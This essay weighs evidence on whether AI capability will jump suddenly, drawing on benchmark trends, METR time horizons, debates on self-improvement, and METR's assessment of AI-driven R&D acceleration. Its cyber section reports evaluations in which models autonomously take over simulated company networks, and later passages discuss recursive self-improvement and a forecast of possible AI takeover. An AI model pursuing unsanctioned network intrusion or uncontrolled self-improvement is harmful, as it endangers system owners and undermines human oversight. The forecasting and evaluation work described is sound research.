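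Yet chess computers seemed to overtake people suddenly, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The Elo formula helps explain why. If a program's rating is *d* points above its opponent's, then:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A program rated 200 points below the champion should score about 24 percent, and one rated 200 points above should score 76 percent. Because of this threshold effect, a program that steadily gains those 400 points goes from likely loser to likely winner even if its rating never jumps.

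The other success was AlexNet, a neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest in recognising objects in photographs. The winning error rate had fallen from 28.2 percent in 2010 to 25.8 percent in 2011, or 2.4 points in a year. AlexNet cut it to 16.4 percent a year later:

(25.8 − 16.4) ÷ 2.4 − 1 ≈ 2.9 years

AlexNet's error rate was a clear break from the earlier trend, but that trend consists of only two contests. The model's main effect was to persuade researchers throughout the field to adopt neural networks, and an error rate for photographs can't measure that influence.

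Chess ratings and ImageNet scores both measure narrow skills, where large jumps should be easier to find than in general ability. Two cases are too few to establish a rate, but they show that an AI result can astonish people without being ten years ahead of its trend.

### Abilities that appear suddenly with scale

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) drew attention to what looked like jumps in language models' abilities. On some tasks, models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size, and then improved sharply. The paper called these abilities *emergent* because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models.

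Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose that a model must write ten symbols correctly to get a sum right, and has the same independent chance *p* of getting each symbol right:

chance of a fully correct answer = *p*¹⁰

As *p*, the chance of writing each symbol correctly, rises from 60 to 80 percent, the chance of a fully correct answer rises only from 0.6 to 11 percent. It reaches 35 percent when *p* is 90 percent, and 90 percent when *p* is 99 percent. A researcher who plots only fully correct answers sees scores stay near zero and then climb steeply, even though the model has improved steadily at writing each symbol. When Schaeffer and his co-authors gave partial credit, most of the jumps they examined became smooth.

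This explains the jumps, but they still matter, because a customer who needs a correct sum gets little value from nine correct symbols out of ten. Researchers may also find the smooth measure only after the ability appears, so the measure might not have helped them predict it.

In their 2025 safety plan for Google DeepMind, Shah and colleagues accept both points but distinguish single tasks from general ability. They found that on most tasks where researchers had reported emergence, the sudden gain was no more than 50 percentage points, and that in only a few cases did a model go from chance to more than 90 percent. These cases included GPT-3 on mathematical word problems and GPT-4 on judging whether a bet had been sensible, a task researchers had picked because larger models tended to do worse on it. In both cases, the computing power used for training had grown roughly tenfold or more,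 so intermediate models might have shown a more gradual rise.

Averages over many tasks were much easier to predict. In one study that Shah and colleagues cite, researchers predicted a model's average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using models trained with a twentieth of the computing power. In another, forecasts of scores on two broad tests after a tenfold increase in computing power were off by up to 20 points. So sudden jumps on narrow tasks happen, but the evidence up to 2025 contains no equally sudden jump in general ability.

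Most of these studies changed only a model's size. Shah and colleagues caution that progress might look less smooth if researchers also included better ways of using a finished model. Asking a model to reason step by step, for example, helps only once the model is large enough. If someone outside a company discovered such a technique, every user of an existing model could suddenly gain abilities that the company had never tested.

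### Combined measures of capability

To see whether general ability has jumped over time, researchers need a measure that lasts. Most AI tests become too easy within a few years, so a long record has to combine several. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind Epoch AI's index. They assume that each model has a capability *C*, and that each test has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*:

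score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model scores 50 percent on a test whose difficulty equals its capability. Since many models have taken several of the same tests, a computer can find the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. The method doesn't depend on any assumption about how capability changes over time.

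In Ho and colleagues' data, the best models' progress sped up in April 2024 from 0.352 units a year to 0.689. On the scale Epoch AI uses for its published index, that is a rise from about eight points a year to about 15. Ho and colleagues also tested their method on simulated data with no acceleration, and on average it wrongly detected one 38 percent of the time. On its own, a change of slope in this index is therefore weak evidence of acceleration.

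Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checked the result with four measures: the index, METR's time horizon, a set of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to early data and checked how well they predicted later results. On the first three measures, two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, described the data best. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

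The published capability scores allow a rough estimate of that jump. The best model in June 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 1.81. In September OpenAI released its first reasoning models, one of which, o1-mini, scored 2.16. At the earlier rate, the size of the jump is:

(2.16 − 1.81) ÷ 0.352 − 0.25 ≈ 0.74 years

That is about nine months. A ten-year discontinuity would have required a model to gain more than 3.5 units at once, over three times the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The largest recent change in general AI progress would therefore fall below AI Impacts' threshold.

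It is also unclear how general the change was. On WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best, though the data from before reasoning models covered only about a year. The three measures that sped up mostly concern programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields, which makes it easier to train reasoning models on them. Epoch AI warns that abilities whose results are harder to check may not have improved as much.

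### How long a task AI can complete

METR's measure avoids one weakness of ordinary tests, because a time horizon has no maximum score. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates it. Skilled people do more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. AI systems then attempt the same tasks. For each system, METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the time people needed. The system's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent.

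GPT-5, for example, had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

From 2019 to 2025, the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months. Epoch AI found that growth became 40 percent faster in October 2024, soon after the first reasoning models. According to Globaia, a website that charts global trends, the longest time horizon rose from two seconds in 2019 to roughly 17 hours in April 2026. That is about 15 doublings, or one every six months on average.

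METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. In the January 2026 version, people had completed only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR estimated the times for the rest (METR, 2026). If a new model now jumped from 20 hours to 200, these tasks could not reliably show it. METR's long record is therefore good evidence that there was no enormous jump before spring 2026, but it provides little evidence about the months since.

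### One trend or several bursts

A smooth curve can also consist of several bursts. Suppose three new technologies each make AI ten times as capable over two years and then produce no further gains, and each begins as the previous one ends. Capability would rise a thousandfold in six years at a fairly steady rate, but it would then stop rising if no fourth technology arrived.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, proposed that something like this explains METR's record. In their model, the time horizon depends on the quality of the underlying language model and on how well developers have trained it to reason:

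time horizon = *k* × base ability × (1 + *m* × reasoning ability)

Here *k* and *m* are constants, and each ability follows its own S-shaped curve. Because reasoning multiplies what the base model can do, it can keep total ability rising after base ability levels off. They estimated that base ability grew fastest in November 2024, and forecast that reasoning ability would grow fastest in June 2026. They expected progress to level off unless there was another breakthrough.

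Ge and colleagues also fitted a single S-curve to the whole record, which put the point of fastest growth on June 6, 2025. At that point, such a curve has reached half its maximum. GPT-5, released two months later, had a horizon of a little over two hours, so the maximum could not have been much above four and a half hours. Later results have ruled that curve out, because by April 2026 the record was about 17 hours, far too high even if METR's estimate was off by a factor of two.

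The two-curve version is harder to test because its forecast stayed close to METR's trend until July 2026. METR's tasks can't show whether the forecast was right after that, but other evidence doesn't suggest a plateau. According to Globaia, METR estimated in November that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed.

The idea of separate bursts does not depend on that forecast. It fits the change that Epoch AI found when reasoning models appeared, and the large share of efficiency gains that came from the transformer. But Ge and colleagues had only 15 models in their data, and they chose their curves after seeing it. They presented growth in bursts only as a plausible alternative to steady exponential growth.

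### Cyber skills in 2026

In 2026, AI's ability to break into computer systems rose well above its earlier trend. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index. Most of the tests measure how well a model can develop an *exploit*, a way to attack software through a known flaw. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released to selected organisations in April, was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

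A jump equal to seven months of progress is small compared with those in ships and explosives, but this trend was very fast. In February, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months. At the newer rate, task length grows by a factor of 2.8 in seven months.

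The jump was narrow even within cybersecurity. Epoch AI could not tell whether Mythos Preview was much better at finding unknown flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded in May in 21 notable organisations was 262 percent above the 2025 average. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million worth of access to its models for finding flaws, so people were also searching much harder. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms.

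In Epoch AI's updated version of the index, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also scored far above the old trend. Hanson had said that two big advances in a row would be stronger evidence of lumpiness. They could also mean that the trend has become steeper, and AI Impacts' method would treat them that way.

AISI's tests are closer to a real attack. A model has to take over a simulated company network from start to finish without human help. In April, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network, which it did in three of ten attempts. The rate of complete attacks therefore rose from zero to 30 percent, but the average number of steps completed rose only from 16, for the next best model, to 22. In its next update, AISI reported that a later version of Mythos Preview had also completed the attack on its second network.

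The most abrupt result came on December 1. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder network, with stronger security and no planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never took it over, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in every run they completed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, whose twelfth run stopped because of a technical fault, and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. With so few runs, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate could be as low as about 78 percent.

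Other tests of the same models show large gains, but nothing so extreme. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from a company that evaluates AI's cyber skills, reports results on two other sets of tasks. FrontierCyber asks models to find new flaws in real software and hardware, and CyScenarioBench asks them to carry out a whole attack:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy, completed runs | 0% | 100% |
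| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |

The difference probably arises partly because Zero Energy is all or nothing. Suppose an attack has 30 steps and the model can't retry any of them. If it has a 90 percent chance of succeeding at each step, it will complete the attack only 4 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step it will succeed 74 percent of the time, and at 99.9 percent it will succeed 97 percent of the time. Real models can retry, so this example only illustrates how a moderate gain in per-step reliability can turn near-certain failure into near-certain success.

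That does not make the result harmless, because an attacker also cares about taking over the whole network. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, success on Zero Energy went from no runs to every completed run, a larger step than Shah and colleagues' safety plan can handle. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the test was in some ways easier than a real attack. OpenAI's safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a mistake in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

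It is less clear whether these results reflect a jump in general ability. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI increasingly sees cyber skills as a by-product of general improvements in programming and working independently. If so, the models could have crossed a threshold in cybersecurity through steady general progress. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3* describes a dispute over Mythos Preview's place on the general index. The writer Ramez Naam calculated that it was far above the trend for Anthropic's models but only slightly ahead of OpenAI's, so the field as a whole had not sped up. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt questioned whether that calculation meant much.

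These results also don't show whether capability jumped relative to inputs. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, a May 2026 review of signs of faster progress, Todd warned that a striking result on tasks for AI agents was a single data point. The result might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute that developers could not sustain.

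## Are there good reasons to treat AI as an exception?

AI has mostly progressed smoothly so far, but this may change near human ability because some of the expected causes of a jump have barely begun to operate. However, many of these causes, such as thresholds and sudden insights, also affected older technologies, so the base rate from those technologies already includes their effects. A forecaster needs a cause that is new in AI, or much stronger there than in older technologies, to justify setting that base rate aside.

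### Why large fields tend to progress smoothly

Companies spend billions of dollars a year on general AI capability and employ thousands of researchers to improve it. Shah and colleagues think this makes a jump less likely. With so much effort, the work splits into many smaller problems, and a leap on one of them usually raises overall capability by much less.

Some of these problems are *complements*, meaning that progress on one is worth little without progress on the others. Suppose an AI agent completes a programming job only if it understands the request, writes the code and finds its own mistakes, and it succeeds at each step 60 percent of the time:

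0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 22%

If a breakthrough makes the AI's code perfect, its success rate on the whole job rises to 36 percent. The rate can't rise further until developers improve the other two steps.

Other problems are *substitutes*, meaning a gain on one can take the place of a gain on another, so total progress is roughly the sum of the gains. Suppose a company has 25 teams looking for ways to make training cheaper, and each contributes an average of 4 units of progress a year, for a total of 100. If one team has a breakthrough worth ten times its usual contribution, the total for that year is 136, which puts the company about four months ahead of schedule.

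Ordinary luck averages out in the same way. If each team's yearly contribution has a standard deviation of 4 units, as large as its average, then:

standard deviation of the total = √25 × 4 = 20 units

A single team's results therefore vary widely, but the total typically varies by only 20 percent. This calculation assumes that the teams succeed or fail independently. If the correlation between each pair of teams were 0.5, the standard deviation of the total would be 72 units. Shah and colleagues claim only that progress on different problems is partly independent.

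Both mechanisms can fail. Averaging works poorly if one contribution is far larger than the rest, as the transformer was in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction of training efficiency. Removing the last bottleneck can also cause a jump. If the programming agent succeeded 99 percent of the time at each of two steps and 10 percent at the third, raising the third to 99 percent would lift its overall success rate from about 10 to 97 percent. Researchers have a strong reason to work on the third step long before the other two reach 99 percent, but they may not know how to improve it.

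Shah and colleagues also accept that a large enough change of method could create a new set of problems, with a different rate of progress. The old base rate might no longer apply in that case.

### Solar panels, rockets and new ideas

Yudkowsky debated the same question in 2021 with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Christiano had predicted that the world economy would double over four years before it first doubled in one year. He reasoned that a slightly worse AI would come before an incredibly powerful one and would already have a large effect. Yudkowsky expected economic growth to stay ordinary until a powerful AI suddenly ended the world as we know it.

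Yudkowsky accepted that some earlier version of a technology always comes close. An hour before the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction, for example, physicists had a uranium pile that could not quite sustain one. But he denied that a version that comes close must have nearly the same effect. He argued that AlphaGo added little to earlier AI but still broke the trend in Go-playing strength.

In a related online discussion, Christiano challenged a reader who doubted his forecast. He said that people work hard on anything obviously valuable, and that in fields with a lot of spending, most progress is gradual by most measures. He argued that the reader's reasons for expecting an abrupt advance in AI would apply equally to solar panels, fusion reactors, rockets and semiconductors, so if the reasons were good, abrupt advances should be common in the history of those technologies. Christiano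 agreed that nuclear weapons were an exception, but said that people could explain what made them unusual. He thought nobody had done this for AI.

The reader replied by distinguishing "qualitatively new ideas" from incremental improvements to existing technology. New ideas are much harder to predict, but the first version of one is often only slightly better than what already exists, so it changes a technology's rate of improvement more than its current level. On this view, progress can look gradual at almost every point even though much of it comes from new ideas, and forecasters will still be wrong if they extrapolate past the arrival of a new idea. Solar panels and semiconductors are consistent with this view because they also had to be invented.

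Christiano answered that a new idea usually starts out worse than the old technology. In a small field, nobody may notice until it takes the lead. In a large one, people start investing well before that. Suppose an old method improves by 10 percent a year, while a new one starts at a sixteenth of its performance and doubles every year. The new method catches up after *t* years, when:

2^*t* ÷ 16 = 1.1^*t*, so *t* ≈ 4.6

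The record never jumps, but its growth rate rises from 10 to 100 percent a year. Anyone who tracks both methods has more than four years' notice of this change, but the record alone gives no warning.

The two disagreed less than it first appeared. Christiano thought it fairly likely that AI would look quite different within 20 years, but unlikely within five, and the reader agreed that progress over the next year should be predictable. They differed more over how much warning a new idea would give. The reader argued that ideas in software take less work to turn into products, and that a dangerous AI might not need a user interface. Christiano acknowledged that a private project could put in perhaps 20 person-years of work before announcing anything, and that outsiders would see the result as a jump. He thought such surprises were becoming rarer, but the secrecy of today's leading AI companies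 makes that less certain.

Christiano's challenge is a good test for any claim that AI is special. "Someone might have a brilliant idea" fails, because people have brilliant ideas about solar panels too, but an argument could still pass if it identified a cause of sudden jumps that is present in AI and absent in solar panels.

### Humans and other apes

One possible reason to treat AI as an exception comes from biology. Humans and chimpanzees have similar brains and recent common ancestors, but only humans have built nuclear reactors. Yudkowsky argued that evolution shaped human brains for tasks such as chipping stone axes and outwitting other people, and that the same brains could also do nuclear physics. A small change in design can therefore add ability in many areas at once.

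Christiano argued that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness the way an engineer would. The traits a process selects for can improve steadily while other traits change abruptly. AI developers do select for usefulness, so he expected it to rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky objected that this shows only that AI might develop differently from brains. He argued that a small evolutionary change had still had very broad effects, and that AI researchers could find a change like that too.

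Katja Grace's AI Impacts review of such arguments, first published in 2018, makes the same point about evolution as Christiano does. It also suggests that humans may owe their success less to individual intelligence than to language, which lets groups share and build on inventions. People had much the same brains for tens of thousands of years before anyone farmed, which gives this idea some support.

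A related argument is that the human brain is mainly a larger ape brain, so AI might improve greatly once developers give it more hardware. Grace replied that if extra hardware brought such large gains, developers would already be using a lot of it by the time AI reached any given level. Computing power has grown rapidly since then, which fits that reply.

The comparison with apes is good evidence that a small change in design can produce broad ability. It is weaker evidence that developers will go from narrow to broad ability in one step, because they test each new model for skills that evolution did not select for.

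### Thresholds near human ability

Shah and colleagues find threshold effects the most convincing reason to expect a jump. For instance, an AI might reason too incoherently to finish any long project, then become coherent enough to finish many kinds at once. Step-by-step reasoning also has a threshold, since it helps only models above a certain size. But average performance with it improves smoothly as models grow, and the threshold is just the size at which it overtakes answering directly.

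Their broader reply is that other technologies also have thresholds, such as the width of the Atlantic for aircraft, and jumps are still rare. This answers the general argument from thresholds, but it is weaker if AI has a threshold that affects far more tasks than any earlier one did. Coherence over long projects might be such a threshold.

Grace gave an economic reason why thresholds may matter less than they seem to. Suppose guns that fire at 500 metres per second are a hundred times as useful as slightly slower ones, and today's guns fire at 100 metres per second. Manufacturers would then accept costs up to nearly a hundred times higher to reach 500. The first such gun would be a jump in speed, but not much of a jump in value for money. Early atomic bombs fit this pattern, since they were not clearly cheaper per ton of explosive power than conventional explosives. Grace did not know how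 well the theory holds in other cases, and it works only if developers can foresee the threshold and reach it by spending more.

The point at which AI overtakes people is another possible threshold. A machine slightly worse than a worker may be worth little, while one slightly better may replace the worker entirely. Grace doubted that this would produce a general jump, because people vary widely in skill and machines overtake them at different times on different tasks. People can also use a machine for the parts it does well, as drivers did with computer navigation long before cars could drive themselves. This doesn't always work, since a driver who is still steering can't make use of a computer's reaction speed.

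Grace also considered several arguments that depend on how AI systems are built and used:

| Proposed cause of a jump | Grace's reply | What would make it stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can run many copies of the first AGI at once | The copies would replace software that is only slightly worse | Another cause that makes the first AGI far better than existing software |
| The first AGI may start at a high level on some new measure | An important new ability would also cause a jump in older measures, such as profit | Evidence that valuable technologies tend to start high |
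| Intelligence may depend on one simple algorithm | People have invented many simple things, and jumps are rare | Evidence that simple inventions often cause jumps |
| AlphaZero mastered several games with one method | Perhaps few people had tried to improve on that measure | A large recent jump in AI on a measure people had worked on |

Grace judged all of these reasons weak, partly because jumps seemed rare. When she wrote the review, AI Impacts had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years. It later found 88, of which 20 were robust. The group had looked for trends likely to contain jumps, so this doesn't show that jumps are common, but it weakens every reply that relies on their rarity. The transformer's effect on training efficiency may also come close to meeting the condition in the table's last row.

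### A new paradigm on existing computers

A *paradigm* in this debate is a basic method of building AI, such as training large language models. Byrnes (2025) argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that language models will never reach *superintelligence*, meaning AI that is far better than people at almost everything, but that an undiscovered paradigm will. His main evidence is the human brain. Its cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, and the instructions for building the whole brain fit in a fairly small genome. He infers that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that researchers have not found yet.

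If researchers find the new method, Byrnes expects a single gaming graphics chip to be enough to train a human-level system from scratch. He thinks that once the method does anything impressive, researchers will need zero to 30 more person-years of work to reach superintelligence. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario puts the equivalent work at millions of person-years. Byrnes expects the last stage to take two years at most, and perhaps only a single training run.

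AI does not need to improve itself for this to happen. Byrnes refers to a formula by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which in plain terms is:

speed of improvement = effort applied ÷ difficulty of improving

Most people who expect AI capability to rise fast think research effort will increase sharply as AI joins in, but Byrnes thinks progress will become much easier once researchers have the right method.

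Byrnes conceded that breakthroughs of this kind are rare in technologies with enormous profit potential. His exceptions included Bitcoin, wheels on suitcases and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. The suitcase is a poor comparison for AI because nobody was spending billions of dollars a year on improving luggage. Byrnes also pointed to the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unproved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. He argued that a long search does not show that the answer is complicated, because many proofs look elegant once found.

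Ryan Greenblatt replied in 2025 that researchers would build a poor version of the new paradigm before a good one. They would probably combine it with language models, and they would get it working on very large computers first. He expected someone to automate large parts of AI research on a much bigger cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip.

Much of their disagreement is about how quickly a new kind of AI would pass through the range of human ability. Byrnes compares it with AlphaZero, which took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled player but little more to far surpass people. Greenblatt estimated that Go programs of this type gained two to four standard deviations of human skill with each tenfold increase in computing power. He placed a skilled player 2 standard deviations above the median player and a strongly superhuman program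 7.5 above, a gap of 5.5:

increase in computing power needed = 10^(5.5 ÷ gain per tenfold increase)

With a gain of 4 standard deviations, the program needs about 24 times as much computing power. With a gain of 1.2, which Greenblatt expected for AI at about the level of top human experts, it needs about 38,000 times as much. If computing power grows fourfold a year and nothing else improves, the 24-fold increase takes a little over two years and the 38,000-fold increase nearly eight. Better algorithms would shorten both times. Greenblatt could also imagine the gain rising to 4–6 standard deviations by the time of AGI, in which case AI could pass through the human range within months.

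Greenblatt gave rough probabilities for the most sudden outcomes:

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| A small team with less computing power than 32 H100s (data-centre chips) goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks | about 3% |
| AI suddenly advances by at least two years' worth of progress before it can fully automate AI research | about 10% |
| The same size of advance at any time before extremely powerful superintelligence | about 20% |

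The 3 percent estimate applies only if no better-resourced group has already built powerful AI and others are not deliberately holding back. Greenblatt said he would go slightly higher out of respect for people who think this is more likely. He also thought many people in AI safety underrate the chance of a large sudden advance. All three figures are judgements rather than rates calculated from past cases.

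He saw the huge investment in AI as evidence against the small-team scenario, because people who expected gradual progress had predicted it and believers in the scenario had not. He treated this as roughly halving the odds of the scenario. On this evidence alone, someone who had been 90 percent confident in the scenario should drop only to about 82 percent.

Byrnes answered that his claim covers only the stage after the new paradigm does things language models can't. Before that, it could improve slowly for years without attracting much notice. Another participant objected that evolution must have built the brain from many separately useful innovations, so researchers should be able to benefit from each one too. But whether they do could depend on the order in which they copy them. The modern steam engine developed from simpler working engines, yet someone who copies it part by part may have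 nothing that runs until the last part is in place.

Adding a missing ingredient could raise AI capability more now than it once would have, because language models already contain far more knowledge than any person has and work much faster. If they lack only one ingredient of general ability, the first system to have it might be superhuman from the start. The closest recent precedent, OpenAI's first reasoning models, put general capability only about nine months ahead of trend. OpenAI had a prototype of the reasoning method by November 2023, about ten months before it released the models.

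It is also unclear how new a "new paradigm" has to be. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* describes the history of AI as a family tree, with neural networks in the 1950s, modern deep learning around 2010, transformers in 2017 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. It predicts that AGI will use neural networks, and probably deep learning. If the missing idea branches off from a recent point in that tree, developers could add it to existing models and use their existing data centres, as they did with reasoning. Byrnes's scenario requires a branch from a much earlier point.

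Brains show that other learning methods exist and can produce general intelligence, but not that researchers would need only 30 person-years to get from the first useful version to superintelligence. That short interval is the part of Byrnes's argument that would make AI an exception to the base rate.

### AI that improves AI

AI might be an exception because, unlike solar panels, it may become able to do the research that improves it. Each improvement could then increase the research effort behind the next one. Grace reviewed this argument and replied that feedback loops are common and very rarely become fast and persistent enough to dominate events. She said she would take the argument more seriously if someone found a strong reason to expect an unusually fast loop, or a quantitative model that predicted one.

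Shah and colleagues describe such a model. Let efficiency be the amount of AI work that developers can get from a given set of chips:

growth rate of efficiency = θ × (research effort)^λ ÷ (efficiency)^β

Here θ is a constant, λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly new improvements become harder to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips, research effort rises in proportion to efficiency. The growth rate is then proportional to:

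(efficiency)^(λ − β)

Progress speeds up if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if the ratio *r* = λ ÷ β is above 1. Suppose that λ is 1, so twice the effort produces twice the progress, and that efficiency first doubles in eight months, close to its historical rate for language models. The next doublings would take:

| *r* | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 8 months | 9.2 | 10.6 | 12.2 |
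| 1 | 8 months | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 1.5 | 8 months | 6.3 | 5.0 | 4.0 |

In the bottom row, efficiency would become infinite after a little over three years, so something would have to stop the process before then. In the top row, the feedback loop slowly weakens, as Grace says most feedback loops do.

Nobody knows which row describes AI research. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.83 for computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could be above 1. The middle estimate for computer vision and three other areas was above 1, but the data were too poor to rule out a lower value. The model also leaves out the need to run experiments, which makes its predicted speed too high, and assumes that the number of chips never grows, which makes it too low.

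Even very fast self-improvement could leave capability smooth relative to inputs. Suppose a capability index gains one point for every 1,000 researcher-years of work. A field with 5,000 researchers gains five points a year. If AI systems then add the work of 95,000 researchers, the index gains 100 points in the next year:

100 ÷ 5 − 1 = 19 years

That is a 19-year discontinuity by AI Impacts' method. But each 1,000 researcher-years still raises the index by one point, so a chart of the index against research effort shows no jump. The extra research causes the sudden change, and developers could in principle anticipate it by tracking how much work AI does.

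This makes self-improvement the strongest reason to set aside a rate of jumps per year. Research on past technologies was limited roughly to what people could do, and that effort seldom grew twentyfold in a year. Self-improvement is a much weaker reason to set aside a rate of jumps per unit of research effort. Shah and colleagues hope that AI will speed up safety research too, so that a jump in calendar time would look more gradual relative to the work done to prepare for it. That depends on developers putting enough of the extra effort into safety, and on AI being as good at safety research as at making AI more capable.

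### Evidence of acceleration at Anthropic

The best evidence that this feedback has begun comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, examining performance data for released and unreleased models, records of computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees.

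METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI means recursive self-improvement). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

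Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast from the AI Futures Project, calculate that AI alone is making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. Applying the 80 percent to the logarithm of the total speed-up gives a similar figure:

2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of an effect that large by November. They all now expect AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

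This is evidence of faster progress, but it isn't yet a jump. After a year at 1.7 times its old pace, a company is about eight months ahead of its earlier trend. To get ten years ahead in one year, it would have to progress 11 times as fast as before. Whether AI is an exception to the base rate depends on whether the speed-up keeps growing, because a feedback loop that stays at 1.7 times would be no more of an exception than many earlier improvements in research tools.

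The size of the speed-up is also uncertain. Lorica reports that METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the tests, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other laboratories. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR says much of the redacted material is open to several interpretations.

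In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as a plausible cause. Anthropic had said only that it might meet the threshold imminently. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

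METR found no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. This weakens the subproblem argument for now, though bottlenecks often appear only after the other steps have sped up. If AI made writing and analysing research ideas ten times as fast, researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips to test them.

Christiano has also changed his forecast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that he now expects very rapid progress very soon, thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to 12 months, and wants developers to pause. The new forecast is compatible with his argument about solar panels, because he never claimed that gradual progress had to be slow or safe. It fits less well with his prediction that the world economy would double over four years before it first doubled in one, because it leaves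 little time for a four-year doubling.

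## How far should these base rates move a forecast?

A forecaster has to convert a count of medical discoveries or past inventions into a rate per year, then adjust that rate for what they know about AI, before using it to estimate the chance of a jump in the next ten years.

### From discoveries to years

Of the 101 promising papers in *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications*, one led to a widely used treatment. If 100 new discoveries each had the same chance and succeeded or failed independently, then:

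chance of at least one success = 1 − (100/101)^100 ≈ 63%

Even if each discovery is unlikely to succeed, a field that makes many discoveries can therefore produce successes fairly often. The 101 papers appeared over five years, or about 20 a year. At that rate, one year's papers have an 18 percent chance of including at least one eventual success. With 200 such papers a year, the chance would be 86 percent.

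These figures show how the arithmetic works, but they are a weak guide to medicine because they rest on a single success. Given sampling error alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.025 to 5.4 percent, so the chance of at least one success in 100 discoveries could be as low as 2.5 percent or as high as 99 percent.

Discoveries are also rarely independent. Suppose the 100 discoveries form ten groups of ten, and everything in a group relies on the same idea, so that all ten succeed or all ten fail. The field then has only ten separate chances:

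1 − (100/101)^10 ≈ 9.5%

The expected number of successes is still about one, because each group that succeeds produces ten successes at once. Dependence makes periods with any success rarer, but those periods contain more successes. This probably applies to AI, because many training methods depend on the same design and chips.

Long lags matter most in a growing field. If a field makes the same number of discoveries every year, a lag delays the first success but doesn't change how many arrive each year after that. If the field is growing, this year's successes come from a time when it was smaller:

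successes arriving this year = discoveries this year × success rate ÷ (1 + growth rate)^lag

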